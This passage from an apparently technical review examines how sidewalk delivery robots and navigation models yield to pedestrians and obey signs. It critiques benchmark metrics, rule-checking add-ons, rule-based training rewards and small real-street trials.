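| Crosswalk with pedestrians | 3.8 | 4 | 57.2 |
| Person gesturing to stop | 1.7 | 1 | 21.3 |

The general-purpose models pull the overall averages down. ViNT succeeded in 0.6% of trials with nobody present, so its failures with pedestrians don't show how well it gives way to people. The sidewalk-trained models are more informative because they usually succeed on an empty sidewalk. Their success rate falls by more than half when they meet a group or a queue.

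The rows of the table are only roughly comparable. Success was higher when a pedestrian overtook the robot than when nobody was there (93.6% against 60.2% for MIMIC). An overtaking pedestrian is unlikely to help the robot, so the two sets of trials probably differ in some other way, such as the number of obstacles. If the pedestrian trials are easier in that respect, the table understates how much pedestrians lower the success rate.

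The short crosswalk trials without pedestrians are the right baseline for the crosswalk trials with them. In that baseline, the nine models had an average success rate of 43%, and OpenPilot succeeded in 95.2% of trials. With people crossing from in front and behind, OpenPilot succeeded in none and hit someone in 99.8% of trials.

A robot that steers around a person signalling it to stop avoids a collision but still fails. Failures like this seem to have been common. The models hit the gesturing person in 21.3% of trials, stopped correctly in 1.7%, and failed in some other way, such as driving past or leaving the sidewalk, in the remaining 77%. OpenPilot hit the gesturing person in 15.6% of trials and an ordinary standing person in 11.4%, so the gesture does not appear to have reduced collisions.

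CityWalker had the best score for gestures, 11.6%, but it also froze the most often. On the long generated routes, it froze 2.6 times per 100 metres and averaged 0.34 metres a second. A robot that often stops for no reason will sometimes stop in the right place by chance, so this score is poor evidence that CityWalker interpreted gestures correctly.

When a person walked towards it, InternVLA-N1, the model that takes language, hit them in 8.4% of trials. In its successful trials, its closest distance to the person averaged 1.35 metres. The figures for S2E were 45.6% and 0.86 metres. Liu and colleagues suggest that models like InternVLA-N1 may be useful for reasoning about social situations. But NoMaD, a far smaller model that takes no language, did equally well, with 8.2% and 1.44 metres. InternVLA-N1 and NoMaD both failed at least 80% of trials on an empty sidewalk, so many of their runs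 probably ended before they got near anyone. A better test would add "stop if someone signals to you" to InternVLA-N1's instruction and see whether it stopped more often.

### Thirteen failures per delivery

On the long routes, the simulator counts each failure, returns the robot to the nearest waypoint and lets it continue the trial. OpenPilot did best in the generated scenes, with 0.68 failures per 100 metres: 0.32 collisions, 0.24 departures from the sidewalk and 0.12 freezes.

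Liu and colleagues apply this rate to a typical 2-kilometre food delivery, which gives 20 × 0.68 = 13.6 failures, each needing a person to take over. They put the hourly rate at 32.6. But at OpenPilot's stated average speed of 1.19 metres a second, the delivery takes 28 minutes, which gives about 29 failures an hour. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain the difference.

OpenPilot's rate in the scanned scenes was similar, at 0.74, but it was measured over very little driving. All the failure rates for these scenes are multiples of about 0.184, which implies roughly 540 metres of route in total and just four failures for OpenPilot.

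On these routes, OpenPilot's failures per 100 metres fell from 7.57 after training on 10 hours of sidewalk recordings to 1.80 after 300 hours and 0.68 after 1,000. But the 1,000-hour version never got across the busy crosswalk, and it stopped for only 3.8% of gestures. People seldom hold up a hand to a delivery robot, so ordinary recordings may contain too few examples to learn from.

### Practice on the two hardest encounters

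Liu and colleagues therefore generated examples of the rare cases. They used a planning algorithm to produce 500 successful simulated runs each for the busy crosswalk and the gesture, then fine-tuned FlowPilot on these runs. They repeated the tests in simulation and on a real robot, with ten real trials per encounter at two locations.

| Encounter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Busy crosswalk, simulated | 13.6% | 69.0% |
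| Busy crosswalk, real | 0% | 40% |
| Gesture, simulated | 0% | 49.0% |
| Gesture, real | 0% | 50% |

The real-world results were four successes in ten trials and five in ten. With so few trials, the true success rate at real crosswalks could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. The improvement is still encouraging because the model was trained only in simulation.

FlowPilot's training also gives a clue to why it had failed. The part that processes images was kept frozen, and training mainly updated the parts that turn its output into movement. The frozen part must already have detected something that set these scenes apart, but FlowPilot had not learned to act on it.

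FlowPilot may have learned to stop for anyone standing in its way, not specifically for the gesture, because the person in the demonstrations stood facing the robot when it stopped. The published before-and-after results cover only the two encounters used in training. Testing the fine-tuned model with a person whose arms are lowered would show whether it responds to the gesture. If it stopped for that person too, it would be safer than before but would get stuck behind people who were simply standing in its path, such as someone waiting for a bus.

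### Pedestrians who follow a script

Scripted behaviour makes a test repeatable. Each model encounters the same kind of person at the same distance, so researchers can tell whether a robot handles queues but not oncoming people. Collecting 100 examples of each on a real street would take a long time.

However, these pedestrians do not behave like people who have noticed a robot. Someone on a real crosswalk would usually slow down or step aside, so the 57.2% collision rate is not an estimate of how often a robot would hit people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters are more varied and subtle than their rules capture.

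The simulated pedestrians on the long routes use ORCA, an algorithm in which each party makes part of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. A robot that never yields may still avoid collisions because the pedestrians move out of its way, and it would then receive full credit if scored by collision count. Researchers could detect this by running the same scene with and without the robot and measuring how far the pedestrians' paths change.

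### Misreading the scene or misjudging it

A robot that fails to give way may not have detected a person walking towards it, or it may have detected them and chosen the wrong action. To distinguish these failures, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, asked VLMs questions about real scenes instead of letting them steer.

The scenes are 60 clips, each 2.5 seconds long, from recordings of robots that people drove through a university campus. Each scene contains 6.65 people on average. Each person has a numbered marker, and a second image shows everyone's position from above. The 4,968 multiple-choice questions cover where people are, how they move, and how the robot and each person respond to each other. Options for the last type include "avoiding", "yielding to" and "not considering". At least five people answered the questions for each scene.

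A model's score, called the probability of agreement, is the share of human respondents who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions. If three of five people chose "avoiding", a model that answers "avoiding" scores 0.6 on that question. Because people disagree, even a model that always picked the most common human answer would score only 0.74.

| | All questions | Positions | Movement | Interaction |
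|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Simple hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini, the best VLM | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average individual | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The rules use the tracked positions of people in the scene. If a person's path crosses the line from the robot to its goal, the rules output "avoiding". This crude approach beat every VLM tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

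To measure the effect of misreading, Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the most common human answers about positions and movement, then asked the interaction questions again. Its score rose by about 0.06, which closed roughly half the gap to the score of the most common human answer and brought it close to that of the simple rules. However, one of the supplied answers, whether the person is in the robot's way, almost reveals whether the robot should react. A follow-up experiment on this point found smaller gains, though still on every question. Misreading therefore seems to cause some of the errors, but Gemini also made many when given the correct facts.

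Average scores overstate how well the models judge when to give way, because most people in a crowded scene call for no response. When asked what the robot was doing in relation to a person, o4-mini answered "not considering" 84% of the time and was rarely far wrong. When it answered "yielding to", no human respondent had given the same answer in 57% of cases. For GPT-4o the figure was 85%, from about 33 cases.

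Munje and colleagues also had the models choose the robot's next position from several marked on the image. Without help, o4-mini matched the human driver's choice 36% of the time. Adding its own answers about the people in the scene raised this to 39%, and adding the human answers raised it to 46%. The human answers stated whether to avoid or yield to each person, so some of the remaining errors must come from choosing a position that doesn't fit that judgement. Other mismatches may not be errors, since the driver's choice is unlikely to be the only polite one.

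### A crowded crossing

Sun, Wu and colleagues' *TongSIM* (2025), a simulator with a crossing test, also uses human drivers as the standard. A four-legged robot must travel at least 40 metres through a circular area with a 20-metre radius, where 30 pedestrians move at random. The total score out of 100 weights time efficiency and success at 20% each, and avoiding collisions and keeping out of people's personal space at 30% each.

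A person steering the robot by keyboard scored 92.7. Two conventional systems used the same route planner but different local steering methods. One, which samples many possible paths and combines the best, scored 43.1. The other, which picks a speed and direction for the next moment, scored 10.4 and succeeded in 10% of trials.

The results do not isolate the cause of the gap between people and planners, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the planners' lack of social understanding. Neither planner has any social knowledge, yet they differ by almost 33 points, so ordinary skill at predicting and avoiding moving objects must matter a good deal. The test included no agent driven by language or by a VLM, so it does not show whether such an agent would close the gap.

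### A score that rewards standing still

The Social Navigation Score combines arrival and courtesy in one number. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *MetaUrban*, used it in a simulator of generated streets with about ten moving pedestrians, cyclists and machines per block. It is the average of two parts:

SNS = (STL + PSC) / 2

Success weighted by time (STL) works like success weighted by path length (SPL) but uses travel times instead of distances. *SONG* (2026) defines personal space compliance (PSC) as the share of steps at which the robot is at least 0.5 metres from the nearest person.

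A robot that never moves and has nobody near it has an STL of 0 and a PSC of 1, so it scores 0.5. PPO-ET, an agent trained with an emphasis on safety, came close to this. It succeeded in 5% of trips and scored 0.52, slightly more than PPO-Lag, which succeeded in 17%.

In *UrbanVLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model that takes camera images and written route instructions, such as "turn right in 30 meters", scored 0.87. STL cannot exceed the success rate, so the published figures set a lower limit on each model's PSC:

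| Model | Success rate | Social Navigation Score | Lowest possible PSC | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ET | 5% | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| PPO-Lag | 17% | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| PPO | 34% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| IQL | 36% | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| UrbanVLA | 91% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

UrbanVLA's lead comes from reaching the goal, and its score is not evidence that it left people more room. Its PSC could be as low as 0.83, while PPO-ET's was at least 0.99. Li and colleagues nonetheless take the score as a sign that UrbanVLA keeps comfortable distances and yields to pedestrians.

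UrbanVLA also had a higher collision cost, a measure of how often a robot hits obstacles or other road users. Li and colleagues point out that a robot that completes more trips travels further and meets more obstacles, and that UrbanVLA relied on cameras while the other models had laser scanners. Reporting the collision cost per 100 metres would show how much of the difference comes from distance. The simulator also moved UrbanVLA straight to each point it chose, up to 1.5 metres away, whereas the other models had to steer and accelerate, which further weakens the comparison.

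Reporting arrival and courtesy separately avoids rewarding a robot for standing still. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates its social measures only over successful trips, so that failed trips do not dominate the results. This excludes the failures, which may be the worst cases.

### Distance and courtesy

Even a separate PSC measures only distance, and its threshold is a matter of choice. *RESONATE* (2026), a test of service robots, uses Edward Hall's zones of distance between people: intimate up to 0.45 metres, personal up to 1.2 metres, social up to 3.6 metres and public beyond that. A robot that passes someone at 0.6 metres gets full marks for PSC, but TongSIM counts this as an intrusion.

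Distance also does not show who gave way. If a pedestrian steps into the gutter to keep a metre from an oncoming robot, the robot scores as well as if it had moved aside itself. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes measures of how much each party does to resolve a conflict or make it worse. In one example, a robot overtakes a woman who cannot see it behind her. The robot fully resolves the conflict if the standard is avoiding a collision, but 36% of it remains if the standard is about a metre of free space.

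Timing also matters. In *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot in residential hallways changed lanes when a person was still more than eight metres away, and people viewed its movement more favourably. A robot that swerves at the last moment could pass at the same minimum distance and get the same proximity score.

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, compared such scores with people's opinions. They recorded 24 runs of a real robot among walking people and had 70 participants rate each run for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early the robot adjusted its path. Numerical measures, including time spent in Hall's zones, reflected some of what participants noticed but missed important subjective factors. The participants watched overhead animations rather than encountering the robot in person, so their ratings may not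 reflect how it feels to have one approach closely from behind.

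## Repairs: checking rules at run time and training on them

A repair also tests an explanation for the violations. A component that reads signs should help if agents break rules because they cannot read signs, and a different reward should help if they do so because training rewards only arrival. Researchers have tried both kinds of repair, checking the robot's moves as it travels and changing how they train the navigation model.

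### A checker that can overrule the agent

Wen and colleagues built an add-on for existing agents, the Semantic Navigation Rectification Module (SNRM). It needs no training and leaves the base agent unchanged. It works in five steps:

1. The base agent proposes a move, and a small object detector scans the panorama for possible signs. If it finds none, the agent makes its move.
2. If the detector finds a possible sign, the software prepares two pictures: a wide view with the sign outlined and an enlarged crop of the sign.
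3. SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores the crop against a list of 177 rule names and picks the closest match.
4. A VLM receives both pictures, the rule name and the proposed move. It reasons in writing, then approves the move or replaces it with a legal one.
5. If the VLM replaces the move, the software plans a detour on a small map.

The VLM needs the wide view because a close-up of a no-right-turn sign doesn't show which street is on the right.

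The map starts empty, with the agent at (0, 0). It marks a target one unit away in the direction of the forbidden move, at (sin Δθ, cos Δθ), where Δθ is the angle between the agent's heading and that direction. After each step, the software estimates the agent's position from its moves and picks the next place with the lowest cost:

cost = distance to the target + λ if the place is close to one already visited

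The penalty λ is large, so the agent rarely turns back.

Suppose an agent travelling north reaches (0, 0) and should turn right towards a target at (1, 0), but a sign forbids the turn. The VLM sends the agent straight on to (0, 1). Going north or west from there would leave it 2.24 units from the target, while going east would leave it 1 unit away, so it goes east to (1, 1) and then south to (1, 0). The software also compares the current view with the view where the detour began. If the two are too similar, the agent is probably going in circles, so the software forces a different route.

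The target is the place where the forbidden move would have led, not the destination, which a *Touchdown* agent cannot locate on a map. In this example, the agent also arrives facing south instead of east, and it still has to work out how the rest of its directions apply.

### Fewer violations, and slightly more arrivals

Wen and colleagues added SNRM to FLAME and to the much smaller Loc4plan. The table shows the constraint violation rate (CVR) and task completion (TC) before and after, in percent.

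| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, CVR | 21.17 → 12.47 | 33.68 → 16.35 | 41.79 → 22.53 | 33.89 → 23.68 |
| FLAME, TC | 24.36 → 24.36 | 17.90 → 21.45 | 11.43 → 17.40 | 8.95 → 9.94 |
| Loc4plan, CVR | 39.45 → 36.48 | 38.67 → 29.97 | 40.80 → 33.64 | 33.42 → 27.00 |
| Loc4plan, TC | 13.01 → 14.07 | 10.95 → 12.48 | 10.42 → 12.61 | 7.30 → 7.96 |

The largest gains were for FLAME at level 3, where CVR fell by 19.26 percentage points and TC rose by 5.97. Even then, its TC was less than half the roughly 40% it reaches on ordinary *Touchdown* streets.

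FLAME's successful trips also became less direct. At level 3, dividing success weighted by path length (SPL) by TC gives an average directness of 0.79 without the checker and 0.60 with it. This is consistent with the agent now finding legal ways around the signs, which it seldom seemed to do before.

At level 1, the checker cut FLAME's CVR by 41% but Loc4plan's by only 8%, although it should read a given sign equally well for both. The two agents may have encountered different signs, or Loc4plan may have spent more time off its route. The violation rate with SNRM also depends on the base agent, so a designer cannot assume that the checker will work as well on another robot.

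At level 4, FLAME with the checker had a CVR of 23.68%, but VELMA had a CVR of 23.77% with no checker and almost no information about the signs. A CVR of about 24% at this level is therefore not in itself evidence of sign-reading. SNRM was probably still reading many signs, because FLAME with the checker did much better than VELMA at the other three levels.

### Removing parts of the checker

To find out which parts of SNRM matter, Wen and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran FLAME at level 4.

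| Version | CVR | TC |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 33.89% | 8.95% |
| Full checker | 23.68% | 9.94% |
| Without the outlined sign and close-up | 26.86% | 8.88% |
| Without the retrieved rule name | 25.94% | 9.02% |
| Without the detour map | 21.28% | 6.53% |

Without the map, the agent stopped at signs that it had no way round, which lowered both violations and arrivals.

The version without the map had a CVR of 21.28%, which also gives a rough idea of how often the checker fails to prevent a violation. A checker that recognised every sign and blocked every forbidden move would have a CVR of zero, so this one must have missed signs, misread them or approved moves that they forbade. Some of the inserted signs may also have been illegible. Logging the detector's output, the retrieved name and the VLM's answer at each violation would show which step failed.

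The list of 177 rule names gives SNRM an advantage it would not have in an unfamiliar city, because the test's signs come from the same categories. SigLIP always returns the closest name on the list, even if the sign's rule is not on it. However, removing the retrieved name raised CVR by only 2.3 points, so most of the improvement does not depend on knowing the list in advance. A fairer test would remove some categories from the list but keep their signs on the streets.

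The choice of VLM made a larger difference. In the same test, LLaVA-1.6 had the lowest CVR, 21.17%, but its TC was only 7.74%. Wen and colleagues describe it as overly conservative. Pixtral, the largest of the five VLMs tested, had the highest CVR, 29.74%. FLAME completed fewer trips with three of the five VLMs than with no checker.

Some of those lost trips could be due to false alarms, in which the VLM replaced a legal move. Wen and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but they state that about 60% of the rules on the test's signs affect the agent's actions, so the checker also has to leave the agent's moves unchanged at many signs. An engineer would want the false-alarm rate as well as CVR, because a robot can comply with the rules and still stop needlessly for signs that don't affect it, such as parking signs.

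### The delay at each step

The checker adds time to every step, even when there is no sign. In a timing test with FLAME on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, it raised the average step time from 0.095 to 1.158 seconds. The checks ran on about a quarter of the steps, which took 3.852 seconds on average, while the others took 0.217 seconds.

*Touchdown*'s photographs do not change while the agent waits for a check, so the delay cannot cause a violation there. On a real sidewalk, a robot moving at 1.1 metres a second would travel about 4.2 metres during one check. It would have to slow down or detect the sign from far enough away.

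Wen and colleagues also tried a VLM that had half as many parameters and did not write out its reasoning. The average step took 0.319 seconds, but CVR was 26.31%, compared with 18.61% for the larger version and 36.86% without a checker. The trips in this test differ from those in the tables above. The smaller version also ran its checks on only 14% of steps, which accounts for part of the time saved.

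### Whether sign information changes behaviour

SNRM reads the sign and overrules the agent, so its results do not show how an agent would behave if it were given the sign's meaning and could still choose its own move. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this in an experiment with cars. It gives a driving model the type of each nearby sign, so the model does not have to read the sign from an image. After fine-tuning on the test's rules, the model complied in 90.3% of trials.

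The experimenters then repeated 580 trials with the signs still in place but their types hidden, so the model received them only as unidentified objects. Compliance fell to 28.9%, so the model had been using the sign types and had not just learned to drive more carefully. The one exception was a crosswalk sign, for which compliance stayed at 100%. *TrafficSignBench* attributes this to the road markings and visible pedestrians, which gave the model the same information.

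The result may overstate how much a model needs sign types, because this model was trained with them and then run without them. A model trained without them might have learned to use other cues. Still, Rule-VLN lacks a comparison of this kind for FLAME, and the 28.9% shows that a model can comply quite often without any information about the signs.

### Rules that a person states in words

Another way to avoid sign-reading is to tell the robot the rules. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a user type instructions such as "avoid the grass" or "pass the car on the left". A language model converts each instruction into four fields: an object, a side to keep to, a speed, and whether the robot may cross the object. The robot finds the object with a camera and a laser scanner, then marks it on a grid of costs from 0 to 255. A standard path planner uses this grid without modification.

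Forbidden grass gets a cost of 255, the same as a wall, so the rule is a hard constraint. A preference for one side is a soft cost, represented by a slope of rising values. The grid can also correct the laser scanner when it detects a curtain in a doorway as an obstacle, letting the robot go through if the user says it can.

In simulation, the robot reached its goal while obeying every instruction in 80% to 90% of trials, depending on the task. Two earlier systems, BehAV and InstructNav, succeeded in 40% to 60% of trials that involved following or avoiding a region, and in 20% to 30% of trials that combined all the tasks. They received the same instructions, so a robot given a rule in words must also connect those words with the right area and plan accordingly.

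Huo and colleagues also report that 84% to 89% of the robot's path length was consistent with the instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the success rates. In three of the four tasks, 90% of trials succeeded, so full compliance in the successful trials alone would bring the average to at least 90%, but the reported averages were 89%, 87% and 85%. Either the success criterion allowed small departures from the instructions or the path measure was stricter.

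The grid itself may also cause some violations. NORM-Nav represents each object as a rectangle aligned with the grid, so the rectangle around a diagonal strip of lawn would include part of the sidewalk. A delivery company could type in general rules for its robots, but not the rule on a sign that went up that morning.

### A gate that tells the robot to wait

SNRM determines where an agent may go, but a robot at a crossing must also determine when to go. At every step in the *Walk With Me* system, a VLM receives the camera image and the next part of the route, and returns "proceed" or "stop and wait" with a confidence score. The robot moves only if the answer is "proceed" and the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it stays still, takes a new picture and queries the VLM again. After a limited number of attempts, it hands control to an operator.

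Zhang and colleagues ran 20 real trials, five for each of four requests:

| Request | Successes |
|---|---|
| Deliver milk tea to Building B | 4 of 5 |
| Deliver a package to Building A | 3 of 5 |
| "I want to go for a walk" | 3 of 5 |
| "I want to go shopping" | 2 of 5 |

These results do not show whether the gate prevented violations, because Zhang and colleagues did not count violations or run the system without the gate. A trial in which the robot gave up at an unsafe crossing counted as a failure, so a gate that correctly kept the robot from crossing could lower the success rate. The paper illustrates one trip on which the robot stopped for a traffic light and resumed when the crossing became safe. Zhang and colleagues also found that VLMs sometimes disagreed about ambiguous scenes.

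A person could test the gate without putting anyone at risk by steering the robot to many crossings, some on red and some on green, while the software recorded what the gate would have done. The records would show how often the gate output "proceed" on red and how often it output "wait" when crossing was safe.

### Teaching a model where it may walk

Unlike training, which is done once, a run-time check takes time at every step. Wen and colleagues preferred a run-time add-on partly because retraining is expensive and can make an agent worse at navigation. Guo and colleagues chose training instead, and trained SocialNav in three stages.

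SocialNav has two parts, a VLM that interprets the scene and a smaller network that draws the path. In the first stage of training, both learn from walking videos and simulated routes, and the VLM also learns about rules. It learns to outline permitted ground from the 1.2 million annotated images. It also trains on 825,000 explanations that a larger VLM wrote for navigation decisions, and on a million general questions about images.

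In one example, the goal is ahead and to the right, across a road. The trained model's explanation is that a diagonal path would put the robot in a traffic lane and the pedestrian light is green, so the robot should go straight over the crosswalk. SocialNav does not have to generate such an explanation before each move. The path network uses the VLM's internal features, so the explanations help only if training the VLM to produce them improves those features.

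In the second stage, the VLM stays fixed and the path network learns from 340,000 recordings of real robots. The third stage uses reinforcement learning in a simulated city with an exact map of permitted ground. The model tries several paths and learns to favour those with higher rewards, and again only the path network changes.

The main reward compares the path's clearance with that of an expert's path:

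R_social = 2 × σ((d_path − d_expert) / 0.5)

Here d is the average distance to the nearest forbidden ground, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A path scores 1.0 if its clearance matches the expert's. Half a metre more clearance raises the score to about 1.46, and half a metre less lowers it to about 0.54.

### The reward worked only with the knowledge

Guo and colleagues tested versions of SocialNav with and without the rule annotations and the other reasoning data from the first stage. The last column again leaves out the zeros for failed trips.

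| Version | Success rate | SPL | Distance compliance rate | Compliance within successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without annotations, imitation only | 82.2% | 77.8% | 69.8% | 85% |
| Without annotations, reinforcement learning added | 80.0% | 78.9% | 68.1% | 85% |
| With annotations, imitation only | 84.4% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| With annotations, reinforcement learning without the clearance reward | 84.7% | 78.5% | 61.4% | 72% |
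| With annotations, full reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 77.4% | 82.5% | 96% |

Without the annotations, the reinforcement learning reward appears to have had no effect on where the robot walked. Training lowered the distance compliance rate from 69.8% to 68.1%, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it made compliance worse. But the success rate also fell, by about four trips out of 180, and compliance within successful trips stayed at 85%.

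The design of the third stage may explain this. Training changes only the path network, which relies on the fixed VLM to identify what is in view. If the VLM's features hardly distinguish a lawn from a plaza, the path network can learn little from a reward for avoiding lawns. With the annotations, the same training raised compliance and slightly increased the success rate, with a small drop in SPL.

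The fourth row gives the table's most direct evidence about training objectives. This version had the same annotations as the full model, but its reinforcement learning rewarded only progress, evenness of steps and resemblance to the expert's path. Its compliance within successful trips was 72%, compared with 93% for the version without reinforcement learning, so a model that had learned where it may walk became much less compliant when its reward left out the rule. The progress reward depends on the straight-line distance between the start and end of a path, so it favours cutting a corner over following the sidewalk round it.

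Each row seems to come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but a fall from 93% to 72% is large. The table doesn't show which part of the first stage mattered, because Guo and colleagues added the outlines, explanations and general questions together. Adding them separately would show whether the robot needs written reasoning.

Better answers about rules do not guarantee better behaviour. *VbotNav-0* (2026) gives examples of a navigation model's answers before and after it was trained on questions and answers. Before this training, its answer about a crosswalk included yielding to pedestrians but did not explicitly require a stop. Afterwards, its answer required both. In another scene, its answer before training wrongly treated traffic as keeping to the left. These examples show that the model's answers about the rules improved, but only a navigation test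 could show whether it also stopped at the crosswalk.

### The same method with a larger model

*ABot-N0* applies SocialNav's method to a larger model, trained on 16.9 million example routes and 5 million reasoning samples. In SocNav Bench, ABot-N0 had an SPL of 79.2%, compared with 77.4% for SocialNav. Both had 96% compliance within successful trips.

ABot-N0's higher SPL comes from completing more trips, since dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average directness of 0.90 for both models. It therefore doesn't show that a larger model can comply without taking longer routes. *ABot-N0* presents this training as a way to ensure strict adherence to social norms, but 96% compliance falls short of that. ABot-N0 also has no version trained without the rule-based reward, so its results do not add to the evidence on causes.

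### Training a car on the Highway Code

A map of permitted ground cannot express a rule such as giving way to someone at a crossing. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving model on three rules from the UK Highway Code: safe speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations.

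The model first learned to copy an automated driver's actions in about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model proposed four actions for each image, and software estimated where each would take the car a moment later. A separate VLM listed facts about the scene, such as whether the road was wet or a pedestrian was waiting to cross. A logic program used these facts to determine which rules applied and whether each action complied. Each action scored +1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it broke, averaged over those rules. The score also included a small bonus for compliance and a penalty for differing from the automated driver's action.

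The table shows how often the model complied on about 3,600 test images. The figures for individual rules are converted from the published scores, and the last column is for the best of three reinforcement learning methods.

| Rule | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Giving way | 0% | 100% |
| Overall | 92.9% | 97.6% |

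After imitation training, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, yet its overall pass rate was 92.9%. If every check counted equally, give-way checks were at most 7% of the total, so failing all of them barely lowered the overall rate. Reports of rule compliance should therefore give a separate pass rate for each rule.

This does not show that imitation cannot teach a model to give way. The imitation model copied the automated driver poorly, with an average throttle error of 47 percentage points. The error fell to 19 points during reinforcement learning, which also rewarded the model for matching the driver, so some of the improvement could come from more imitation practice. Extending the imitation stage by the length of the reinforcement learning stage would have tested this.

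The automated driver also broke some rules itself. On icy roads, the imitation model kept to a safe speed in only 43.6% of cases. Dagda and colleagues explain that the examples did not always comply, so the violations came at least partly from the routes and speeds that the model copied. Feedback from the rules raised compliance to 100%.

Dagda and colleagues removed one rule at a time from the reward to test whether each rule taught its own behaviour. Without the give-way rule, the give-way violation rate rose from 0% to 6.1%. But it also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the following-distance rule, even though the give-way rule was still in the reward both times. These figures only weakly support their conclusion that the effects are specific to each rule. All three rules mainly reward slowing down, so the model may have learned to brake more in general, and the best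 version did brake more often than the other two.

Two features of the test could make the final results look better than they are. The same checker supplied the training reward and the test scores, so if it missed a pedestrian, the model would get no training signal to slow down and the test would record no violation. The test also used recorded images, so the model's driving had no effect on the images that followed. Nobody measured whether the model braked so often that it would hold up traffic.

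### What carries over from cars

A sidewalk robot could use the same general method, with a logic program that contains the local rules and a training reward for following them. Unlike SocialNav's map, such a program can account for whether the light is red or someone is waiting. Sidewalk robots would also need separate scores, because the most dangerous situations can be rare on a sidewalk too.

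The compliance figures for cars do not carry over to delivery robots. A car has a lane, a speed limit and a settled legal status, while a delivery robot may have to find the sidewalk's edge and follow rules written for a new class of device. The Highway Code study also defined giving way as starting to slow down, so a robot that slowed down but still pushed into a group of people would count as giving way.

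Imitation may also teach a model to give way if the examples include enough situations that require it. FlowPilot learned to stop for a gesturing person in about half of trials after training on demonstrations. The zero in the driving study may therefore reflect poor examples or too little training on them, and reinforcement learning may not be the only remedy.

### Causes and remaining violations

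These results best support the view that agents break rules because they fail to recognise what a sign or surface means. SNRM lowered CVR for both agents at every level, and hiding sign types from the driving model removed most of its compliance. Annotations of permitted ground and other reasoning data raised SocialNav's compliance within successful trips from 85% to 93%. A reward for compliance had no visible effect on SocialNav until the model had learned from this data.

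There is also good evidence that the training objective affects compliance. Rewarding progress without a rule term reduced compliance in a model that had already learned where it may walk. The evidence that models copy violations from their training examples is weaker and comes mainly from the icy-road results in the driving study.

Because SNRM and NORM-Nav do not let the agent choose between its directions and a rule, they do not show which it would follow if it understood the rule. A small change to SNRM would test this. Instead of replacing FLAME's move, the software could add the rule's name to FLAME's directions and let FLAME choose. If FLAME still made the forbidden turn when the name was correct, better sign-reading alone would not be enough to make it comply.

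None of the repairs eliminated violations across all the rules in its test:

| System | Violations that remained |
|---|---|
| FLAME with SNRM | CVR of 12.5% to 23.7% |
| Loc4plan with SNRM | CVR of 27.0% to 36.5% |
| NORM-Nav | 11% to 16% of path length |
| SocialNav and ABot-N0 | About 4% of the distance on successful trips |
| Driving model with Highway Code rewards | 0% for giving way, about 10% for following distance |
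| *Walk With Me* | Not measured |

The 4% for SocialNav does not show that it is safer than FLAME with SNRM. SocialNav's figure is a share of distance, most of which may be nowhere near a forbidden shortcut, while CVR counts only steps with a sign nearby. SocNav Bench also does not test whether robots obey signs, and Rule-VLN has no lawns to avoid, so neither repair has been tested on the other's task.

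## Evidence from real streets

Most results so far come from photographs and simulators, where misjudging a red light does a robot no harm. Real-street trials are fewer and smaller, and researchers have mostly counted how often the robots reached their destinations. Reports about commercial robots cover far more travel, but they record complaints and accidents instead of rule violations.

### Twenty trials at a street crossing

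Guo and colleagues tested SocialNav and four older models on a real four-legged robot at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall. Every model made 20 attempts in each place, with the same start and end points as the others. The models ran on a cloud server and steered the robot autonomously. They received the goal's coordinates instead of directions in words.

| Model | Street crossing | Office park | Shopping mall |
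|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| ViNT | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| NoMaD | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| CityWalker | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| SocialNav | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

At the crossing, SocialNav succeeded six more times than CityWalker. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Over all three places, SocialNav succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and CityWalker in 37, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. But 20 attempts at one crossing are little evidence of how either model would do at another.

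For the real trials, Guo and colleagues report only the success rate, not the distance compliance rate they used in simulation, and they did not score whether the robot obeyed signals. A robot that crossed on red counts the same as one that waited for green if both reached the goal. The failures are equally hard to interpret, because a robot would have failed whether it waited too long at the kerb or wandered into traffic. Guo and colleagues describe the 18 successes as robust behaviour in a socially constrained setting, but the successes show only that the robot usually got across.

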